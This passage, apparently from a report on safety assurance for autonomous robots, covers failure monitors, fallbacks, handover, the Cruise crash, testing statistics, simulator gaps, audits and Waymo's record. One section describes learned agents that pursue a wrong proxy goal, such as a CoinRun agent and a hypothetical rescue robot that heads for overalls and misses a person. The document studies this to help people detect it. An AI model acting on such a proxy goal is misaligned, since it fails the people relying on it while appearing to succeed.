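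The monitor detected 98.7% of the failures the researchers caused deliberately and 87.8% of those that arose naturally. These results are encouraging, but the monitor would probably do worse in a hospital, because one operator supplied all the demonstrations and the tissue was artificial. Both false alarms came in the ring task, in 2 of 20 successful runs. The monitor took 0.98 seconds on average to detect a failure, and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. That might be soon enough to stop a robot pulling on tissue, but not to prevent a cut. Huang and colleagues leave the response to an alarm for future work.

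### Foundation models as monitors

Some hazards are hard to detect from movement or appearance because they depend on what an object means. A small flag on a buoy may warn of divers below, but an autonomous boat that has never encountered one can't infer this from the flag's shape. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data, may already have learned what the flag means. Vision-language models, a type of foundation model, can describe an image in words and suggest a response. Because these models are slow, engineers often pair them with a faster monitor that runs them only when a scene looks unusual.

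In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested this idea for an autonomous boat. They used 40 harbour scenes, some of them edited photographs, showing diver flags, people overboard, fires and warning signs. In each scene, software marked numbered paths that stayed on the water. A vision-language model then chose to follow one of the paths or hold position, and at least 11 people judged which choices were acceptable.

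The best model, GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always bearing right in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals for the model and for holding position overlap (52–80% and 31–60%), so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The model took about 16 seconds to choose. Newer models would probably make better choices, but they would also need to make them in time to avoid a collision.

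The models tested recognised fires far more easily than diver flags. Christensen and colleagues found that 64% of the diver-flag answers were in the quarter of all answers that showed the least understanding, compared with 1.4% of the fire answers. Models sometimes gave sensible advice, such as slowing down, without recognising the flag, and an operator reading that advice could easily assume that the model had understood the danger. *Vision and Language* (2026) likewise finds that comparing single frames with descriptions of hazards works poorly for driving hazards that are small or change over time, such as flashing emergency lights.

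The team also tried the system on the water five times. The system chose a path, and the boat followed it until an operator took over with a joystick. A person raised the alert by hand each time, so these runs tested the response but not the detection. The model needed about 30 seconds to respond.

The vision-language model in Huang and colleagues' comparison performed much worse, but it was small and uncalibrated, and had to detect slipping needles from one image per second. Foundation models seem better suited to recognising what a flag means than to monitoring a gripper, so a robot may need both kinds of monitor.

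### Wrong goals in ordinary scenes

Monitors that detect unfamiliar input may not catch a robot pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose the rescue robot that learned to find orange overalls enters a bedroom with overalls on a chair and a person in pyjamas on the bed. It has seen bedrooms, chairs and overalls before, so nothing is far from its training data. Several controllers trained in the same yard would probably all go to the chair, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake. The robot succeeded in its calibration runs by heading for overalls, so the monitor would treat that as normal.

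*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports a related experiment with a CoinRun agent trained in the same flawed way. The agent could ask a better-trained agent for its next move whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, such as the lowest fifth of its confidence levels during training. Asking improved its results even when it asked very rarely, so its uncertainty carried some information about the wrong goal. But the agent asked repeatedly only after it had made its mistake. A search robot that behaved like this might leave the survivor behind and call the coordinator only from the far end of the corridor.

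A monitor is more likely to catch the problem if it checks what the robot achieves. The search robot could carry a separate person detector, trained on different data, that raises an alarm whenever it detects someone and the robot leaves the room without reporting them. The team would need to know what the robot should have done, but not which proxy goal it had learned. This check still depends on the detector recognising people in pyjamas, and a similar rule would be harder to write for a job like surgery, where the right result is less obvious.

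### When a detector increases harm

Adding a detector can make a robot more dangerous, because every alarm leads to a fallback and the fallback may do harm. A simple model shows when this happens. Let $r$ be the chance that a situation is unfamiliar, $d$ the chance that the detector notices, and $q$ the chance of a serious error if it doesn't. Let $f$ be the false alarm rate in familiar situations. As in the stopping rule, $H$ is the harm from a serious error and $S$ the harm from stopping. Then

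$$\text{expected harm} = r\left[(1-d)qH + dS\right] + (1-r)fS.$$

The bracketed part covers unfamiliar situations, which the detector either misses or detects, stopping the robot. The last part covers needless stops. Without a detector, the expected harm is $rqH$.

Suppose 5% of situations are unfamiliar, a fifth of those lead to a serious error if undetected, and $H = 100$. Without a detector, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.0. Now add a detector that notices 90% of unfamiliar situations and has a false alarm rate of 5%:

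| Source of harm | Stopping does little harm (S = 2) | Stopping does more harm (S = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations that the detector misses | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Stops in unfamiliar situations | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| Needless stops | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| **Total with the detector** | **0.285** | **1.95** |
| **Total without it** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

The same detector cuts the harm by more than two thirds in one setting and nearly doubles it in the other. It breaks even at $S \approx 9.7$.

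The second case calls for a less harmful fallback, because a better detector would not fix it. When $S = 20$, stopping in an unfamiliar situation does as much harm as carrying on, since $qH$ is also 20. Even with no false alarms, the total would be 1.0, the same as without a detector. If the fallback had a harm of 5 instead of 20, the total would fall to about 0.56.

False alarms also matter more when unfamiliar situations are rare. The detector reduces harm only if

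$$r\,d\,(qH - S) > (1-r)\,f\,S.$$

With $S = 2$ and 5% of situations unfamiliar, the detector is worthwhile if its false alarm rate is below about 43%. If only 1 situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the rate has to be below 0.8%. The 19 successful runs in the surgical experiment could not guarantee a rate that low.

The model assumes that an alarm comes early enough to prevent the error and that familiar situations are otherwise harmless. It also does not account for how people respond to frequent false alarms, which may be to switch the monitor off. Its main use is to make a team write down an estimate for each quantity and see which one most affects the result.

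### Choosing a fallback

Robots have several alternatives to simply stopping:

| Fallback | When it suits | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is harmless at rest and someone can reach it | A patient keeps bleeding, or the robot blocks an exit |
| Retreat | The way back is known and still safe | The robot lets go of a vessel, or the route has collapsed |
| Continue with reduced ambition | The problem affects only part of the job | The robot has misjudged the problem and the remaining work is also unsafe |
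| Ask | A person can answer quickly from what the robot can send | The answer comes too late, or the person approves without looking properly |
| Hand over | A person is ready, skilled and in contact | The person takes control before understanding the situation |

In the boat experiment, raters judged holding position unacceptable in 55% of the scenes. Christensen and colleagues also simulated the next minute in the ten scenes with a fire. Holding position kept the boat at the same distance from the fire, while keeping its course brought it 4.3 m closer on average. The model's choices took it 3.5 m farther away, although it was slightly closer after ten seconds.

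Continuing with a less ambitious task is often the best choice when the robot can identify which ability it has lost, as with the search robot's broken heat camera. It is a worse choice when the robot detects only that something is odd, because there is no good reason to trust the abilities it would still be using.

Teams can also combine fallbacks. If the search robot found an unfamiliar shape under a blanket, it could stay where it was, send the coordinator a picture and wait one minute for an answer. If no answer came, it could mark the room as not fully searched and move on. Without the time limit, the robot could wait indefinitely for a reply. The best order of fallbacks depends on the job. A robot holding a bleeding vessel should keep holding it while it asks, whereas a robot under a cracking ceiling should leave before asking.

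### Handing control to a person

When an autonomous car hands control to a human driver, the driver needs much more than reaction time, because they also have to work out what is happening. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which a driver needed about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Handover is nonetheless the most tempting fallback to write into a safety case, because it seems to leave the hard decisions to someone competent.

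Operators may have more time to take control of a boat, but they may also need more. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels that suggests people need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple scenarios. A survey about merchant ships gives a figure of several minutes if the officer first has to walk to the controls. In another study, operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one, and whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond affected whether they took over successfully. Overloaded remote staff are also a problem for driverless taxis. In surgery, even a team at the bedside needs time to detach the robot.

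Inattention lengthens the delay. Watching a machine that almost always works is dull, and people do it badly. They also lose skill, because the robot does the routine work that used to keep them in practice. They then have to take over in a difficult or unusual situation, when they need that skill most. Tests on fresh, attentive volunteers who knew that an emergency was coming would therefore be misleading evidence for a claim about handover.

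A person can also take over when they shouldn't. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an operator who doesn't understand what the robot is doing may override a safe action. Operators can also be confused about who is in control. For example, a surgeon may fail to take hold of a clamp that the robot has released because they believe the robot is still holding it.

Handover is still useful despite these problems, but the robot needs another fallback for the time before the person is ready. For example, the draft international code for autonomous ships that Christensen and colleagues worked from requires a ship that leaves its permitted conditions to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control immediately. A safety case for this arrangement needs to show that the robot can stay safe for at least as long as an operator would realistically need to take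 over, even if they were doing something else when the alarm sounded.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise commissioned two investigations, both included in its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their findings into a single timeline and drew safety lessons that were outside the investigators' scope.

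The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the road |
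| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, by which time the car has sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again, with her underneath |
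| +5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest |

In its second movement, the car dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. The Nissan's driver fled.

The car's software had detected a collision and was carrying out a fallback. It would make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact with a person, but pull over out of traffic after a side impact. Just before contact, the car's lidar (laser range-finding) sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software lost track of her position. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

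A map error made matters worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map misplaced the edge of that lane, so the software kept searching for an acceptable stopping place. A camera on the left side of the car had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person.

A fairly crude check on wheel speed eventually stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m. The check worked without recognising a person, which is a good reason to include simple monitors alongside sophisticated ones.

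Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging by taking control. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them before moving. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly.

The stopping rule supports waiting here. The car had just hit something it could not identify and was already stationary. If driving over a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. The software had lost track of the woman, so there were no grounds for assuming the chance was that low. Staying still would have been tolerable after either a frontal or a side impact, so it would have been the safer choice even without identifying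 which had occurred.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she landed in the lane would have avoided contact, but this would have required an instant response. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman considers this analysis too narrow, because the danger began earlier. The car had sped up while she was crossing its lane, having predicted that she would be clear in time. It had also tracked both her and the Nissan without accounting for a possible collision between them. There is little disagreement about the second movement. Exponent found that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

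Cruise then handled the aftermath badly. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff played or tried to play the full video to officials that day, but poor internet connections disrupted three of the meetings and nobody pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

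NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also investigated Cruise after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of its cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

The company estimated that the original fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. If the estimate was right, that much driving had a 5% to 39% chance of exposing the fault at least once.

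## How much evidence is enough before and after release

Cruise estimated that 5 million miles of driving was probably too little to expose the fault in its collision software. Any team can use similar arithmetic to work out how much testing it needs before it can claim that failures are rare. Showing that deaths are rare usually takes more testing than a team can do before release, so the safety case also has to rely on other evidence and on monitoring the robot after release.

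### The limit after no failures

Suppose a robot has the same probability $p$ of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

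$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. After 20, it is about 14%. If an expert surgeon seriously harms 1 patient in 100, a team would need about 300 operations in a row without serious harm to show in this way that its robot is no worse. Trials of autonomous surgery are far smaller.

The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this robot's rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what else the team knows.

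### The 275-million-mile estimate

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that it is at least as safe as this, a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

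This is the most favourable case. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for harder claims and for less serious events, all with 95% confidence:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
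| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers cannot show that self-driving cars are safe before release through test driving alone. Commercial fleets such as Waymo's now cover far more miles than the test fleets of 2016, but most of those miles are driven after release. Developers can test for injuries and crashes much sooner than for deaths, although a car with few minor crashes could still have a rare fault that kills.

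### When old evidence stops counting

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, defends the estimate as a straightforward argument that assumes an unchanging system and pattern of use. More fully, the $3/n$ limit requires that:

- the chance of failure is the same in every trial;
- the trials are independent, so repeating one search a hundred times does not count as a hundred;
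- the trials resemble the conditions the robot will meet in use;
- someone notices every failure.

A software update breaks the first assumption. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer updates the software every month and counts only the current version's miles, a month without a death gives an upper limit of 164 deaths per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. But counting all the old miles would be unsafe, because the update may have introduced a new fault. Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions, so a long record on wide, dry streets gives no upper limit on the death rate on icy ones.

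A team can reduce the testing it needs if it already has good reasons to think the robot is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious way to do this. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The method then assumes the least favourable situation consistent with that belief. Let $\theta$ be the initial confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the team wants to rule out. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

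$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

With $\theta = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 1/10{,}000$ and $p = 1/1{,}000$, about 1,730 clean trials raise confidence to 95%. The $3/n$ rule would require 3,000, though its 95% has a different meaning. If the assessor starts only 50% confident, the number rises to about 3,270. So prior evidence must be fairly strong to reduce the testing needed, and a team that exaggerates it will test too little.

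*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends this approach to evidence gathered under earlier, different conditions. In an illustrative example, a car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence about summer safety as about 120 failure-free summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less because the assessor's doubt about the comparison remains.

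That is a large discount for a change of season that probably makes driving easier. A software update would be harder to justify this way unless the team had strong evidence that the new version was no worse than the old one.

### What each kind of evidence can support

No single kind of evidence covers all the claims in a robot's safety case:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
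|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour in many scenarios, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage | Whether the real robot would behave the same way |
| Staged tests on a track, in a yard or at a bench | Behaviour of the real machine in conditions the team chose | Conditions that nobody thought to stage |
| Supervised operation | Performance in the real job with a person ready to intervene | What would have happened without the person |
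| Formal proof of a component | That the component obeys a stated rule in every case its model covers | Whether the rule and the model match reality |
| Expert review | Whether the scenarios, hazards and reasoning are plausible | How often the robot fails |

Supervised operation is often the closest a team can safely get to real use, but each intervention hides what would have happened without it. If a surgeon grabs a tool just before it reaches an artery, the robot may have been about to stop anyway. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that a safe result after an automatic monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from recorded data, and the answer depends on their model. A falling number of interventions is also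 weak evidence, since supervisors may have come to trust the robot. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on such trends.

Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a model of the system always has some property. For example, a team could prove that the search robot's software never sends "no one found" unless its records show that it saw 95% of the floor and listened for 60 seconds. The proof would cover every possible input, which no amount of testing could do. But it would not help if a dirty lens made the robot record unseen parts of the floor as seen. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend combining proof with testing.

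### Checking a simulator against reality

A team checks a simulator by running the same tests in simulation and in reality, then comparing the results. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports such a comparison for two driving systems, tested with a small model car on indoor tracks. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other had separate parts for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and controlling the car.

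They ran both systems entirely in simulation, entirely in reality, and in two mixtures: a real car receiving simulated sensor data, and a real car whose real sensor data contained virtual objects (mixed reality). A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| Failed runs | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
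| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator underestimated the camera system's performance overall and overestimated the depth-sensor system's. For the camera system, the direction of the error also varied by room. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, so its real-world failures came from perception errors that the simulator had not reproduced.

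These results come from only a few runs of a toy-sized car, so they do not show how large the gap is for a full-sized one. On an easier course, both systems succeeded in every run in all four set-ups. A team that had checked its simulator only on that course would have found perfect agreement and missed the problem.

Teams also need to choose the right measures when they compare simulation with reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured this gap or tried to reduce it. Only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as how closely the sensor data matched and whether the car behaved the same way. Realistic images alone do not establish that a car that passes in simulation will also pass on the road. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judged a simulator by how well it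 suited its purpose. One added that a driving model may behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer.

If the simulator is imperfect but informative, a team can correct its results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down. They ran some trials both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. The basic calculation is

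$$\text{estimated real score} = \text{average simulated score} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated)},$$

where the last average covers only the paired trials. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated searches. In 60 paired searches it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation but 80% in reality. The simulator is 8 percentage points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 82%. The method also gives a range for the error in this estimate.

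Using a simulator saved Badithela and colleagues 20–25% of the real trials they would otherwise have needed when the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72 or 0.59. In another test the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulator saved no trials. The tests with correlations of 0.59 and −0.05 used the same controller and simulator. The main difference was that the researchers left out one of four starting positions in one of them. A team should therefore check the correlation under the conditions its claim covers.

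Other simulators have done better. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success rates. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, although robots scored slightly higher in simulation. Such simulators are good for choosing between two controllers but less useful for showing that serious failures are rare, because they can rank controllers correctly while making all of them look too safe.

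### Verification under SACE and AMLAS

Stage 8 of SACE organises this evidence. The 2026 revision changed the names and descriptions of the stage's documents and updated its argument template. The team now works through four steps:

1. **Strategy.** Decide whether to use testing, formal proof or both, and explain how the planned activities will together give enough evidence.
2. **Plan.** Specify each test and the result it requires. Justify the coverage of the safety requirements, the operating domain, the operating scenarios and rare but dangerous events. Show that the test environment is similar enough to the real one. For a proof, justify the formal rule and every simplification in the model.
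3. **Verification.** Carry out the plan and record the results. Keep a log of what people did, when they did it, what went wrong and how they fixed it.
4. **Argument.** For each safety requirement that relies on testing, argue that the robot passed, that there were enough tests, and that the team carried them out in a trustworthy way.

The third part of that argument is easy to neglect. For the search robot, the log might record that someone moved a dummy into the open after the robot missed it twice. The eventual pass would then be nearly worthless as evidence.

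SACE does not specify a number of tests that is always enough. Hawkins and colleagues say sufficiency is hard to justify partly because autonomous systems lack accepted testing standards. Leaving the number open is sensible because robots differ so much, but it makes the safety case depend on the quality of its reviewers.

AMLAS, York's companion method for learned components such as the search robot's person detector, has six stages:

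1. Define the component's role and which of the robot's safety requirements depend on it.
2. Turn these into requirements for the learned model, including how accurate it must be and which variations in its input it must tolerate.
3. Collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verify the model with data kept separate from its development.
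6. Install the model in the robot, test it there, and show that the robot can cope with the model's remaining errors.

The team builds an argument at each stage, as in SACE. The spleen robot's contact classifier shows why the data stage matters. Testing it on separate recordings did not help much because they, like the training data, lacked examples of tools descending from above. A requirement for relevant data should have led the team to record such examples.

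### How reviewers attack a safety case

A reviewer can start by checking whether the evidence is relevant to the claim. Suppose the claim is that the search robot rarely reports an occupied room as empty, and the evidence is 200 trial searches without that mistake. If the team hid a dummy in only 40 of those searches, the other 160 could not have produced the mistake, so the upper limit on its rate is about 7%, not the 1.5% that the $3/n$ rule gives for 200 searches. If every dummy wore orange overalls, the trials give no limit for people dressed differently.

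Confirmation bias can also affect how a team counts its trials, even when the calculation looks objective. A robot that fails on average once in 100 trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row. Suppose its team expects success, so after each failure it blames bad luck or makes a fix that does not work, then restarts the count. After 20 such attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one has reached 300. The team could then report 300 trials without a failure in its safety case, although the robot is no safer. Reviewers should ask for a record of every attempt and the reason for each restart.

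Another way to challenge a safety case is to look for evidence it leaves out. In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a reason why a claim may be false or its evidence may not support it. Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, an approach in which the case must address defeaters explicitly. For the search robot, these might include failed tests, incidents involving similar robots, and rooms the team excluded as unrealistic. The team should answer each one or record it as an open doubt.

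Wagner and Carlan say that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic accounts of risk. Bad results are harder to leave out when someone is responsible for arguing that the robot is unsafe, preferably a person who gains nothing from its release. This does not remove bias, since even an outside critic may share the developers' assumptions.

### What independent audits check

An audit can involve much less than an independent test of the robot. Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to see whether they applied the policies consistently. They checked the programme against an industry group's guidance and an international standard, ISO 15026-2, which covers the structure and contents of assurance cases. TÜV SÜD also audited the remote staff who advise the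 cars, including their training, and spent several days watching them work.

An audit like this can show that a company skips its own reviews or cannot produce the evidence behind a claim. But Waymo does not describe any test of how the cars drive, and the audit of its processes does not show that its targets are strict enough or that the cars meet them.

If a robot could kill someone, reviewers should be able to choose some of the tests and see the raw records, including the failures. In surgery, for example, an outside team could choose the tissue samples and where to place the blood vessels. This would cost more and might reveal commercial secrets, but the evidence would depend less on what the maker chose to test and report.

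### Watching for failures after release

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to plan how they will monitor the safety case in use. They do this with safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim in the case may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, which directly measure the remaining risk (crashes, broken traffic rules and near misses), from leading indicators, which may give earlier warning (sensor or perception failures).

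The same approach would work for the search robot. Its team might choose these indicators and decide in advance what to do about each:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot rarely misses people | A crew finds someone in a room reported as empty | After one case, withdraw the "no one found" report |
| The person detector works in rubble | The detector and the heat camera disagree | At twice the predicted rate, retest the detector |
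| The robot does not endanger people under slabs | A slab moves under its foot with someone below | After three near misses in 50 searches, keep it off slabs |
| Coordinators respect the operating domain | Someone sends the robot into excluded conditions | After each case, review the limit and the training |

The near-miss trigger is based on the rate predicted in the safety case. If that rate were one near miss per 100 searches, the chance of three or more in 50 searches would be only about 1.4%, so three would be good evidence that the prediction was wrong. After a death, the team should not wait for such evidence, because even one death may reveal a fault that makes further use unacceptable.

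Wagner and Carlan say that a violated claim should start an investigation and may require grounding the whole fleet. Withdrawing a rescue robot entirely could also lead to deaths, so two of the responses in the table only restrict what it may do or report. These restrictions are suitable only if the team can confine the problem. If nobody knew why the robot had walked onto someone, keeping it off slabs might not be enough.

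Near misses are useful evidence because they are more common than injuries, but they do not always predict injuries. A fault like the one in Cruise's software could cause severe harm without first causing many near misses. People also have to notice near misses and be willing to report them. A rescue crew may never learn that the robot stepped beside a buried person, and a company that punishes operators for incidents will hear about fewer of them.

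The records need enough detail to separate needless stops from missed dangers, because the two do very different harm. Salako and Muhammad found that assessments based on records that combine both as "monitor errors" can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously. For the search robot, each record should include the software version, the conditions, what the robot reported and what a person later found.

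### Arguing the case again after an update

An update can make a safety case false without changing a word of it. Suppose the team retrains the search robot's person detector to recognise people covered in dust. It could redo the case as follows:

1. Record exactly what changed, including the training data.
2. Trace every claim that depends on the detector. These include claims about missed people, unnecessary rescues and when the robot calls for help.
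3. Decide which old evidence still applies. Tests of the legs probably do, but the detector's record needs a new justification.
4. Repeat the relevant tests, including every case the old detector failed and a sample of those it passed. Better detection of dusty people may have made it worse at detecting children.
5. Set new predictions for the indicators, then release the update in stages and compare the results with the predictions.

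Wagner and Carlan recommend linking claims to their evidence in software, so that a change automatically marks the parts of the case it may affect. This would make frequent updates more manageable, but the software would follow only the links that someone had recorded. If nobody had noted that the robot uses its person detector to decide where to put its feet, a change to the detector could leave the claim about slabs unmarked.

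Waymo reviews each new combination of hardware, software, vehicle and use before approving it. According to Favarò and colleagues, the company compares the predicted collision rate with those of earlier releases, then checks its predictions against observations after release. This is better than assuming that each version improves on the last, although both checks could still miss a rare fault.

A new place or vehicle can also require outside approval. California's motor vehicle department allowed Waymo to use a new vehicle and operate in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, dated January 2026. California's rule applies to changes that would materially affect the approaches in the existing plan, so regulators don't have to approve every small correction. Someone still has to judge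 which changes are material. For example, the change to the search robot's detector might take up only a few lines in a list of updates but could affect every room the robot reports as empty.

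## Self-driving cars: a strong average record and failures in unusual situations

Waymo, which Google's parent Alphabet owns, offers an unusually good test of these methods because it has published how it argues that its cars are safe and how often they crash, and its recall filings describe what went wrong. On city streets, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But one drove on into floodwater, and others passed stopped school buses or entered closed freeway lanes. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways.

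### Waymo's safety case

Favarò and colleagues divide the hazards in Waymo's safety case into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's hardware and software, such as a sensor that fails. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as pulling out too early. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet. The case therefore covers the whole taxi service, including dispatching, roadside help and the remote staff who give information and directions to cars in difficulty but don't steer them.

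The paper explains how Waymo builds its safety case but does not present the case itself. Outsiders can therefore judge the method but can't check most of the claims and evidence.

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies twelve release criteria before it makes any safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. One criterion is the predicted collision rate, but that would not be enough on its own because it doesn't change when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. A separate criterion therefore covers obedience to road rules. A car that stops at every dead traffic light might never crash or break a rule but still block an ambulance, so another criterion covers improper stops and stranded vehicles.

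Favarò and colleagues also distinguish criteria by level of aggregation, with some applying to single events and others to totals over many miles. Most of the disagreement about Waymo in late 2026 is about which kind of criterion matters more.

### The record on city streets

Waymo's safety data page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It compares the crashes on surface streets with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The page gives percentages and differences, from which these approximate counts follow:

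| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

With only three serious crashes, luck could have made a large difference. To find the range, suppose the cars' true average over this distance were 8.77 serious crashes. They would then have a 2.5% chance of having three or fewer. If the true average were 0.62, they would have a 2.5% chance of having three or more. Dividing both limits by the expected human figure, 57.9 before rounding, gives

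$$\frac{0.62}{57.9} \approx 0.011 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{8.77}{57.9} \approx 0.151.$$

The 95% interval runs from 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes, so even the low end is a large improvement. The interval accounts only for random variation in Waymo's crash count and treats the human benchmark as exact.

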